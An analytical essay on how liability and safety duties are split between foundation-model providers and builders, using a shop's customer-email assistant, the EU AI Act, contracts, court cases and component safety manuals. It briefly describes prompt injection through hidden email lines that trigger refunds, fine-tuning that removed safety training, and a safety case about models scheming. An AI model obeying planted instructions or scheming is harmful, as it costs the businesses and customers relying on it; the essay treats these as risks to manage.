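| Event | Who knows about it | What the builder tests again |
|---|---|---|
| A new snapshot, or an alias that moves to one | The provider, and the builder if it logs version names | Everything that depends on the model |
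| New safety classifiers behind the same name | The provider | Test attacks, and ordinary emails that the classifiers might block |
| A bug fix | The provider | Tasks that use the affected input, such as photographs |
| Fine-tuning | The builder, and the provider if it hosts the model | Everything, plus the provider's refusal tests |
| New instructions, documents or tools | The builder | The tasks they affect |

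OpenAI's notice about the image bug came close to this, since it identified the models, the type of input and the customers who should test again. Providers can fairly object to announcing every classifier change in advance, because that could help attackers and delay an urgent fix. A short notice afterwards would avoid most of this problem and still let builders know that their results may be out of date.

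The shop can also set a trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's announcement. Suppose its assistant fails to ask for a photograph in 2% of damaged-goods complaints. Each week the shop sends it a fixed set of test complaints and counts these failures. If the failures are independent, each of the alarm levels below would cause a false alarm in about 0.4% of weeks, or once in four or five years.

| Test complaints a week | Alarm sounds at | Chance of noticing a rise to 4% that week | Chance of noticing a rise to 10% that week |
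|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 lapses | 11% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 33 lapses | 89% | Almost 100% |

At GPT-6 Luna's price, the larger set would cost about 55 cents a week, and ordinary software could check whether each reply mentions a photograph. The shop would also know the smallest change it was likely to notice. But it could not use a weekly test of this size to detect a change in how often the assistant gives dangerous advice about a battery, so for that it depends on the provider to announce model changes.

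## What law and contracts assign to each party

The shop needs its provider to announce model changes, but the responsibility matrices for AI are voluntary and do not oblige the provider to do so. An obligation can come from legislation, the contract between the two companies, or a court after something has gone wrong.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a model provider

The EU's AI Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. Their providers must keep two sets of documents, according to *Article 53*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text. The set for the authorities includes the results of the model's evaluation. The set for builders must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

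The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a model provider must give application builders. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. The provider must also describe the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate the model, and the data used to develop it.

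This list does not include evaluation results. A provider could supply every item without telling the shop how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an email. The shop could argue that nobody can have a good understanding of the model's limitations without that figure. The provider could answer that the figure is a trade secret, which the Act also protects. The Act's text does not settle which is right.

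The provider must keep the documents up to date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this duty as proactive, so a builder should not have to ask for the documents, whereas a merchant must ask its payment company for a statement of who does what. But the minimum list does not include advance notice of changes, so an updated document helps the shop only if the shop sees it before customers notice the change.

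A builder that receives too little information can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine would not compensate the builder, and fines may be rare at first. The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

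Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to give builders these documents, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

A law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The table combines the main dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with those in its FAQ.

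| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including documents for builders |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
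| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |

### The shop's assistant under the Act

Answering customers' email is not a high-risk use. Because the shop built the assistant, its main duty is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives a customer-query chatbot as an example and suggests a notice at the start of the conversation. If an employee reviews the assistant's drafts and sends the final reply, the shop doesn't need a notice.

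The shop is also the assistant's deployer, even though it cannot inspect the model. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines define a deployer by its authority over whether and how to use a system, which does not necessarily require technical control. The law firm also points out that a label shows how content was made, not whether it is true. A customer promised a returns period of thirty days instead of fourteen would know that a machine had made the promise, but the AI Act does not require either company to get the period right.

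### A version that screens job applicants

Suppose the shop adapts the assistant to read CVs and rank applicants for warehouse jobs. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the provider of such a system must manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, show that it is accurate and robust, and monitor it in use. The shop's legal role depends on how it gets the tool. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 25*, on responsibilities along the supply chain.

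| How the shop gets the screening tool | Provider of the high-risk system | What the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Its engineers build it on a model's API | The shop | Help specified in a written agreement |
| It buys a finished screening product | The vendor | The vendor carries the provider's duties itself |
| It buys such a product and substantially modifies it | The shop | Cooperation from the vendor, unless the vendor ruled out this use |
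| It turns a general-purpose assistant into a screening tool | The shop | The same cooperation, with the same exception |

Under the last row, a shop may become the provider of a high-risk system if its manager regularly uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, even though nobody at the shop has written any software.

In that case, the chatbot's original provider must help the shop comply. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, none of which the shop could get as an ordinary API customer. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in its terms may be enough to do that.

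When a builder integrates someone else's model into a high-risk system, the EU AI Act requires the builder and the supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. The Act makes no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. Schnurr (2026) argues for one in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. He would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the builder concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers avoid it by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted them.

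Schnurr's strongest example is an AI agent that calls a web search service while it runs. The search company may not know that its results feed a hiring tool, and requiring it to negotiate an agreement with every such builder would be unreasonable. If suppliers find the duty too uncertain, they may also refuse to supply high-risk uses, including valuable medical ones.

The proposal is harder to defend for the foundation model. Schnurr suggests that a builder's right to information should grow with an input's influence on the system's risks, and the model is probably the most influential input in a CV-ranking tool. Letting its provider opt out would leave the builder with all the duties but without the help it needs to meet them. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

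If the shop gets its model through a cloud platform, it may have no contract with the model provider. Schnurr proposes that each company make agreements with its direct suppliers, so that the cloud company collects what the shop needs from the model provider. PCI DSS handles nested providers similarly. However, Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 does not require the model provider to pass anything to the cloud company.

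The Act exempts free and open-source tools from the written-agreement requirement, but not open general-purpose models. The publisher of a small open model may therefore owe builders no documentation under Article 53, yet have to reach an agreement with any builder that uses the model for hiring. A publisher can hardly reach agreements with strangers who download its files, and Schnurr's direct-contract condition would remove the duty to do so.

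A screening tool in use before December 2027 falls outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Builders whose provider retires a model every year or so need to know whether switching to the replacement counts as such a change. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

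### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

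If the modifier cannot know or estimate that figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Suppose the shop downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and trains it three times over on 2,000 replies of about 500 tokens each. A common approximation counts six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 3 million tokens ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

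The threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², so the shop would have to use roughly 230,000 times as much computation in training to cross it. A company that crosses it has to document only its modification and the data it added.

The compute used to fine-tune a model is a reasonable proxy for how much it has learned, and a low threshold would burden thousands of small companies. But compute doesn't reliably indicate how much safety training a model has lost, since fine-tuning on ten well-chosen examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. When a builder's fine-tuning falls below the threshold, the original provider's documents describe a model the builder no longer uses, and no one has to document the tuned model unless it goes into a high-risk system.

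The Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding whether the provider or the customer modified a model. On that view, a provider that tunes a model on its own servers at a customer's request could remain responsible for it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the providers' contracts say

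The AI Act entitles the shop to documents and, for hiring, to some help. The contract determines most of what the shop can recover from its provider. Small builders normally accept standard terms, and the terms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for business customers in 2025 were similar on the main points.

- The provider supplies the service without a warranty that its output is accurate.
- The customer must decide whether the output suits its purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both mention human review, and Anthropic also makes the customer warn its own users to check factual statements.
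- The provider defends the customer against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, with exceptions. It gives no similar promise for injuries, discrimination or wrong advice.
- The provider's total liability is generally limited to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

This limit leaves the shop almost nothing to claim. At GPT-6 Luna's price, processing 60,000 emails a year would cost about $33 if each takes one request of the size assumed earlier. A single mistaken refund of €400 would be many times the limit.

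The table compares these terms with CoSAI's division of accountability.

| Event | Accountable under CoSAI | Who bears the loss under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a hidden line and refunds €90 | The model provider for the model's susceptibility, the shop for its guardrails | The shop |
| Advice about a battery gets past the provider's content filter, and the shop compensates the injured customer | The model provider for the filter | The shop, beyond the $33 |
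| A new version stops asking for photographs | The model provider for managing versions | The shop, which pays for retesting and any wrong refunds |

An injured customer never agreed to the limit and could sue the provider directly. But OpenAI's business terms required builders to indemnify it against third-party claims related to their applications. If a court enforced that clause, the shop could have to pay for a suit over a filter it did not run. Courts often read such clauses narrowly when the party seeking indemnity was at fault.

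Providers have a fair defence for limiting their liability. A company that earns $33 a year from a shop cannot insure the shop's business and does not know what the shop sells. Large customers can negotiate better terms. The defence is stronger for losses that depend on the shop's business, such as wrong refunds, than for failures of a filter that the provider runs for every customer.

Usage policies also shift duties to the builder. In 2025 OpenAI prohibited automated high-stakes decisions about employment without human review, and Google had a similar rule. Because these policies allow hiring tools when a human reviews the decisions, a provider could hardly claim under Schnurr's test that it had clearly excluded those tools.

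Builders that download a model get a licence instead of a service contract. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive open-source licences, which disclaim warranties and do not allow restrictions on use. Only 106 of the models' cards mentioned an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has published one for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never clearly accepted. Alibaba may therefore be unable to enforce its safety conditions, and the builder has no recourse when the model fails.

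### How courts have assigned liability

In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

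The decision closely matches the example of the shop's wrong returns period. It is a small-claims ruling that binds no other court, and it did not consider whether a software supplier should share the loss. A deployer has little reason to sue its supplier over $812.02.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software vendor can be liable for hiring discrimination. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because it allegedly did part of their traditional work by rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's criteria.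 In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

If the theory holds, a company that sells a screening tool cannot leave discrimination claims entirely to its customers. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to the provider of the model inside the tool. A model that ranks CVs does more than apply criteria by rote, but its provider may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

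*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing the liability of a model's supplier. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. She also sued Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective or if the company substantially participated in integrating it into a defective product. Garcia alleged that the app's founders had developed its underlying model at Google and that Google had contributed money, staff and technology.

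In May 2025 the judge found these allegations sufficient for the claim against Google to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether a language model can be a defective component. An ordinary API provider is also much less involved in its customers' products than Google allegedly was in Character.AI's. A claimant suing such a provider would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective, which is difficult if its behaviour depends on the builder's instructions.

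### Product liability in the EU and the Colorado law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the shop could be liable for its assistant. The model provider could be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The directive makes them jointly and severally liable. According to the explainer site Agent Liability EU, a claimant can recover from any party in the chain.

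Under the directive, neither company can limit its liability to the injured person by contract. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A model provider would try this defence first. When a case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. This would help a burnt customer who, like the shop, cannot see inside the model.

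The directive would still cover at most one of the shop's six failures, the advice to charge a swollen battery. Only that failure could cause a kind of harm the directive compensates, which is death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are excluded. The provider might also argue that the advice is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, while the opposing argument is that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025, so the other failures remain subject to national law and data protection rules.

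Colorado passed a law in 2024 that divided duties between developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Both had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to give deployers documentation, while deployers had to run a risk programme, assess the system's impact and notify the people affected. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, but developers must still document their systems for deployers, and deployers must still notify people and offer human review of adverse decisions.

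### Who should bear the loss that remains

Statutes and contracts cannot prevent every failure, so someone has to bear the residual risk.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party will prevent the accident if prevention costs less than the accident. Suppose a provider can spend €1 million training its model never to recommend charging a damaged battery, and 100,000 builders use the model. The training costs €10 per builder, and no shop could do as well for €10. But the shop can more cheaply prevent errors about the returns period, because it can block any figure except 14 days with one line of software. Calabresi's rule therefore assigns the loss separately for each type of failure.

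The rule is less helpful when both companies should take precautions. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell studied accidents that both an injurer and a victim could help prevent, and his reasoning carries over to two companies. The figures below are invented.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
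| The provider only (€100) | €100 | €600 | €700 |
| The shop only (€50) | €50 | €500 | €550 |
| Both | €150 | €100 | €250 |

The total cost is lowest when both the shop and the provider act. If the shop bears every loss, it spends its €50, but the provider has no reason to spend €100, and the total is €550. If the provider bears every loss, the shop has no reason to act, and the total is €700. Calabresi's rule would place the losses on the shop, which is better than placing them on the provider but still costs €300 more than if both acted.

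Splitting the loss equally works with these figures. If the shop takes precautions, the provider can spend €100 on its own precautions and reduce the harm by €400, and its half of that saving is €200. But if the provider's precautions cost €250, it would stop taking them, although they would still reduce the harm by €400.

A negligence rule avoids this problem by making the provider pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Otherwise, the shop bears the loss. The provider then spends €250 to avoid a larger bill, and the shop takes its own precautions because it bears the remaining losses. But a court would have to decide how much training against bad battery advice is reasonable, with no agreed failure rate to measure against. In a perfect market, the two companies could also reach the best result by bargaining, but a $33 contract is too small to be worth negotiating.

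Barrett and colleagues instead recommend assigning tasks to the organisations that have the relevant information and capability, or the opportunity to develop that capability. Neither a provider nor a shop that sells torches can therefore avoid testing for battery advice by choosing not to learn about it, and both may have to do the same task. The principle assigns work but does not determine who pays when the work fails.

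The argument for making the provider pay for losses is based on its scale. It can fix a fault once for every builder, spread losses across millions of customers, and notice patterns that no single builder could. It would also have a reason to publish its failure rates, because builders could use them to help it avoid losses. The objection is that the provider cannot see or control how builders use its model. It would have to charge careful builders for losses caused by careless ones, and it might refuse risky uses or stop releasing weights.

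The builder chose the use, earns the revenue, and can decide what the software does without human involvement, and customers know whom they bought from. Payment-card rules leave the merchant with ultimate responsibility for similar reasons. These reasons support holding the shop responsible for the returns period and the €100 threshold. They are weaker for harmful advice, because the shop cannot find a rare failure by testing and could not change the model if it did. Making the shop pay for such failures gives it a useful reason to stop using the assistant for hazard emails, but no way to make the model safer.

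Joint liability lets the injured person recover full compensation from either company, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. EU data protection law already works this way when several companies are responsible for the same damage. A customer burnt after following the application's advice doesn't have to prove whether the model or the shop's instructions caused that advice. Critics usually object that claimants will always pursue the richer company, even if it was barely at fault. Dividing the cost also requires someone to find the cause of the harm, and the contract may already have settled the division in the provider's favour.

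Making the builder liable works less well when the builder is very small. Shavell showed in a 1986 paper that a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a shop with €20,000 in assets faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a €500,000 fire. The expected harm is €500, but the shop can lose only its €20,000, so its own expected loss is €20. It would not pay €100 for a precaution that removed the risk, and a victim of the fire would go mostly uncompensated.

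Joint liability helps here because the provider must pay what the shop cannot. The provider would then have a reason to check builders before giving them access to risky functions, much as acquirers vet merchants. Compulsory insurance would have a similar effect, since an insurer can charge less to a shop that forwards hazard emails to an employee. Both would raise costs for small builders and keep some of them out. That would not be worthwhile for an assistant that only discusses returns, because the shop can pay for its own mistakes. It is easier to justify where a bad reply can injure someone. The EU's directive already does this in part by making both companies liable for injuries whatever their contract says.

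## Component safety documents that state their assumptions

Even if a burnt customer can recover compensation from the provider, the shop still has to decide how far to trust the model when designing the assistant. Carmakers and factory engineers face the same decision when they buy a part from a company that has never seen their product. They rely on a document in which the supplier makes a safety claim about the part and lists the assumptions of use, which are the conditions under which the claim holds.

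A responsibility matrix might assign hardening to the model provider and monitoring to the shop, but the provider could harden the model well without the shop learning how often it still fails. With a conditional claim, the provider would state that the model misreports the returns policy in at most one conversation in 1,000, provided that it receives only customers' emails in English and has the policy in its instructions. The shop could then check whether its assistant meets those conditions and use the figure in its own calculations.

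### Parts designed for an unknown product

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, allows both approaches. If a carmaker and a supplier develop a part together, they write a development interface agreement. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, says it must include a safety manager on each side, the activities each company will carry out, the documents they will exchange and the safety targets. An annex to Part 8 of the standard gives an example (ISO, 2018). The agreement is similar to a responsibility matrix, and it works only if the two companies can plan the project together.

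A company that sells microcontrollers to hundreds of manufacturers can develop the chip as a safety element out of context, a safety-related part designed without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's trade association, describes how this works for software. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the vehicle will place on the part and builds the part to meet them. It lists these requirements and its assumptions of use in a safety manual. It also writes the safety case, the argument and evidence that the part meets the assumed requirements.

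The integrator, the company that puts the part into its product, must then compare the assumed requirements with those of its own vehicle and make sure every assumption of use holds. If it cannot, it must add other safety measures or choose a different part. Microchip, a US chipmaker, requires integrators to fulfil all the assumptions in its manual. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, describes starting an impact analysis when some assumptions do not fit a new use.

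A supplier's safety claim can depend on assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. In an airbag example from ISO (2012), the airbag fires only if circuits linked to two independent accelerometers both close. An accelerometer supplier might therefore assume that the vehicle checks its part against a second accelerometer. A carmaker that installs only that accelerometer could not rely on the supplier's safety claim, even if the part works as it did in the supplier's tests.

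Other industries have their own versions of this document.

| Standard | What the supplier declares | What the integrator must show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | Assumed safety requirements and assumptions of use | The requirements match those of its vehicle, and every assumption holds |
| IEC 61508, industrial equipment | A safety manual with instructions for use and data on how the part fails | The whole safety function reaches the required level in its own plant |
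| EN 50129, railway signalling | A safety case with application conditions | It meets each condition, or has handed it on to the company that runs the railway |
| IEC 62304, medical device software | Possibly nothing | What the device needs from the software, which version it uses, and how it deals with known faults |

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that safety manuals exist because the manufacturer knows how its part fails, while the integrator knows the rest of the system, the operating conditions, and what staff and equipment are available to test and maintain it. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, a specification for industrial communication, accordingly requires instructions for configuring, commissioning and testing a device, along with its probability of failure.

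IEC 61508 requires a safety manual but not a certificate, so a part that comes with a certificate and no manual does not comply. The 61508 Association also warns that the figures on a certificate may describe the best case, and that a safety level applies to a complete function, not to one part of it. For example, a shutdown system with an excellent pressure sensor is still unsafe if its valve sticks.

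Medical device makers often have to use software that comes without such a document. IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for off-the-shelf software that was not developed for a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. The device maker must record the exact version. If a fault could injure someone, the maker must also specify what it needs from the software and review any list of known faults the supplier has published. A company that builds on a foundation model is in much the same position, but it has a model card instead of a list of numbered faults.

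### A safety case that did not transfer

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model provider's safety case as a component document. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing safety engineers and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to write its software with a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5.

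The company was invented, but the safety case was real. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its models were not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own. RobotCorp could make little use of this argument, for three reasons:

- The claim covered only Google's internal use of the models and relied on Google's own oversight.
- It concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million.
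- The argument had weaknesses that neither Google nor the reviewers had resolved.

The problem with oversight is the most general. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues write that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". In ISO 26262 terms, Google's oversight was an assumption of use that RobotCorp could not meet. Barrett and colleagues also expect claims that a model is incapable of harm to become untenable as models improve. The remaining claims would mostly depend on the controls around the model, and builders can use those claims only if providers state what the controls must be.

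They recommend that providers supply three things with a model: the assumptions of use and the obligations these place on the builder, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results for an identified version. They also say that suppliers in every other safety-critical market provide such justifications, but IEC 62304 has rules for components that come without one, which suggests otherwise. The recommendation rests on one role-played trial, which cannot show how much a real company would save with such a document.

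In August 2026 they knew of no frontier developer that made a component safety case available to its customers. Nothing providers have published since appears to change this. For example, in its practices for outside testers, Anthropic sets conditions such as a sealed test environment but promises no failure rate to testers who meet them. A provider may still have given a large customer a component safety case privately.

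### Adding two failure rates

A conditional claim lets the builder calculate an upper limit on failures. Suppose the shop's setting breaks one of the assumptions for at most 0.5% of emails, and the model fails on at most 0.1% of emails when all the assumptions hold. The provider has promised nothing about the other 0.5%, so the cautious course is to count every one of those emails as a failure:

total failure rate ≤ (failure rate when the assumptions hold) + (share of emails that break an assumption)

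total failure rate ≤ 0.1% + 0.5% = 0.6%

For 60,000 emails a year, this is at most 360 failures. The sum is valid even if the two kinds of trouble are not independent, whereas multiplying the miss rates of a model and a filter requires independence. The sum also shows where improvement would help.

| Situation | Model fails | Assumption breaks unnoticed | Upper limit | Failures a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
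| As above | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 360 |
| The provider makes the model ten times more reliable | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.51% | 306 |
| The shop halves the number of breaks | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.35% | 210 |
| The shop's software spots 90% of breaks and forwards those emails to an employee | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 90 |

In this example the shop can do far more than the provider, but it needs the provider's figure to know that. The numbers are invented, however, and if the model failed on 2% of emails, the shop's care would make little difference.

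### Agents built from conditional guarantees

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building whole language-model agents from such claims, with each of three layers guaranteeing what the next one assumes. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three residents' rooms before 15:00 and bring water where needed. The first layer checks the model's plan against the instructions and house rules before the robot observes anything, and rejects visits during rest periods. The second checks current conditions and blocks Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and limits the arm's force as the robot hands over a glass.

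The paper argues that no single filter can replace the three layers, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. The shop's assistant doesn't move anything, but the same reasoning applies to its refunds. Software can check at the start whether the assistant may issue refunds, but it can check who placed an order only after looking up the order.

The paper uses example success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates add up to 23%, so all three layers succeed at least 77% of the time, no matter how their failures overlap. Two other formulas, which the paper describes as exact, give 82.6% and 85.7% for the same example, so the example's inputs cannot all be right. This does not affect the simple sum, but it shows how hard it is to choose consistent probabilities without measuring them.

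Bensalem and colleagues treat the measurement as unsolved. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods, which assume independent trials, do not apply directly. Layers that use the same model may fail together. A builder that changes the model must remeasure all the rates. They therefore present their formulas as a target for certification and do not claim that anyone can yet certify an agent this way.

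### Where the shop's two numbers would come from

The provider is best placed to supply the 0.1% figure. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure, all within the stated assumptions, which is a modest number for a company of that size. But the figure depends on the mix of test emails, which may differ from the shop's mail even if both satisfy every assumption. Suppose the model fails on 5% of partial refund requests and on nothing else. If such requests make up 1% of the provider's tests but 10% of the shop's mail, the provider would measure a failure rate of 0.05%, while the shop's rate would be 0.5%, five times the promised limit. The provider would have to give a failure rate for each type of request or state the mix it assumed.

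Only the shop can supply the 0.5% figure, because only the shop has its emails. It could check a random sample of 600 past emails against the assumptions. If all 600 passed, the rule of three would put the share of emails that break an assumption at no more than 0.5%, with 95% confidence. For assumptions about the shop's own software, such as a limit on refunds, a pass/fail test is enough.

As with the shop's own tests, neither number is reliable against a fraudster, who can break an assumption on purpose, so the sum is better suited to honest customers and ordinary mistakes than to prompt injection.

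The break rate also depends on the provider. If the provider replaces the model and the shop notices two weeks later, the shop has relied on an outdated claim for nearly 4% of the year. A short gap in communication could outweigh everything the shop does to keep its mail within the assumptions.

### Assumptions of use for the shop's model

Suppose a provider wrote a one-page document for customer-support assistants. It might claim that the model misstates the returns policy in its instructions, or requests a refund that the policy forbids, in at most 0.1% of conversations of each listed type. It would also list what the claim doesn't cover, such as product-safety advice and unequal treatment of customers. The conditions below are a draft, and the periods and quantities are only examples.

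| Subject | Assumption of use | How the shop shows that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Input sources | The model receives the shop's instructions with the full returns policy, the customer's email, any photographs, and that customer's order record. It receives no web pages or other attachments. | Tests of the software that assembles each request |
| Excluded subjects | Software forwards emails that mention a battery, smoke or an injury to an employee | A fixed set of hazard emails |
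| Languages | Emails are in English or French, whether or not the writer is fluent. Software forwards other languages to an employee. | A sample of 600 emails every quarter |
| Permitted actions | The model can request an order lookup or a refund and nothing else. Software refuses refunds on other people's orders, holds those above €100 for approval and caps the daily total. | Pass/fail tests of the software |
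| Monitoring | The shop logs both sides of every exchange and runs 1,000 test complaints a week | The logs and weekly results |
| Version | The claim covers one dated snapshot with one set of safety classifiers | The model name logged with every reply, and the provider's notices |
| Incident reports to the provider | Within five working days, the shop reports any reply that contradicts the claim, with personal details removed | Its incident records |
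| Incident reports to the shop | Within five working days, the provider reports any weakness that could push the rate above 0.1% and any change to the classifiers. It gives 90 days' notice before retiring the snapshot. | A contact address that someone reads |

The list resembles the complementary user entity controls in a SOC 2 report, but it supports a claim about the model's replies instead of the provider's security. The final row places an obligation on the provider, without which the shop could not tell whether the condition in the version row still held.

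Suppose the shop later lets the assistant change delivery addresses. This would break the assumption about permitted actions, so the shop could no longer rely on the 0.1%. A responsibility matrix would look the same, because every task would still have the same owner. The shop would have to test the new function itself, ask the provider for a wider claim, or have an employee make the changes.

### Open-ended uses, long lists and liability

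A model provider could start with a common use, such as customer support, because people use foundation models for too many purposes for any provider to list the conditions for each. Suppliers of chips and communication software, which are also general-purpose, make claims about only some of their products' functions. Builders with other uses would get no claim and would be no worse off than they are now.

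The comparison with chips has a limit, however. ZVEI explains that a software component often contains functions a particular car does not need, and the integrator must make sure the car's software never calls them. The shop can similarly refuse to carry out actions that are not on the list. But it cannot switch off the model's ability to discuss batteries, because that advice comes through the same channel as an answer about returns. The forwarding rule catches only recognised hazards. Conditional claims are therefore more promising for what an assistant does than for what it writes.

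Another objection is that the list would be too long to follow or too vague to test. Safety engineers already have this problem. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily miss the checks a safety manual requires, and *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) examines how hard it is to apply the approach across a supply chain that runs from chipmakers to carmakers. A long list is also a problem because the failure rates add up. If 20 assumptions could each fail for 0.5% of emails, the upper limit would be 10.1%, too high to be useful to the shop. A vague assumption, such as "appropriate human oversight", is worse because nobody can measure how often it fails.

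Providers could meet most of this objection by including only assumptions that a builder can test, and preferably ones that the builder's software can enforce. Enforced assumptions add almost nothing to the sum, so a long list of them does little harm. The rule would exclude the assumption that no email contains hidden instructions, since the shop cannot check that. If a provider can't make a claim about refunds without that assumption, the shop learns, before connecting the model to the payment system, that it has no assurance against prompt injection.

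The objection about liability is harder to answer. A provider could write conditions so strict that nearly every failure falls outside them, then blame the builder for breaking one. Such conditions could also strengthen the provider's defence as a component maker under the EU's product liability rules. The shop has less to lose under its contract, because standard terms already leave it with almost all the losses. In return, it would get a specific figure that it could test, and could cite if the model fell short, which may be one reason a provider would hesitate to publish the figure.

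An independent assessor could prevent some of the abuse. The 61508 Association thinks assessors should refuse to certify a sensor that runs safety-related software if the manufacturer leaves the software out of the assessment. Assessors could likewise reject a document whose conditions rule out the use for which the provider sells the model. It would also help if a broken condition counted against the builder only when it contributed to the failure. If the shop skipped a weekly test and the model misquoted the returns policy in an ordinary English email, the missed test would not excuse the provider. A large carmaker can negotiate such a rule with its suppliers, but a small shop would need it in a standard or in law.
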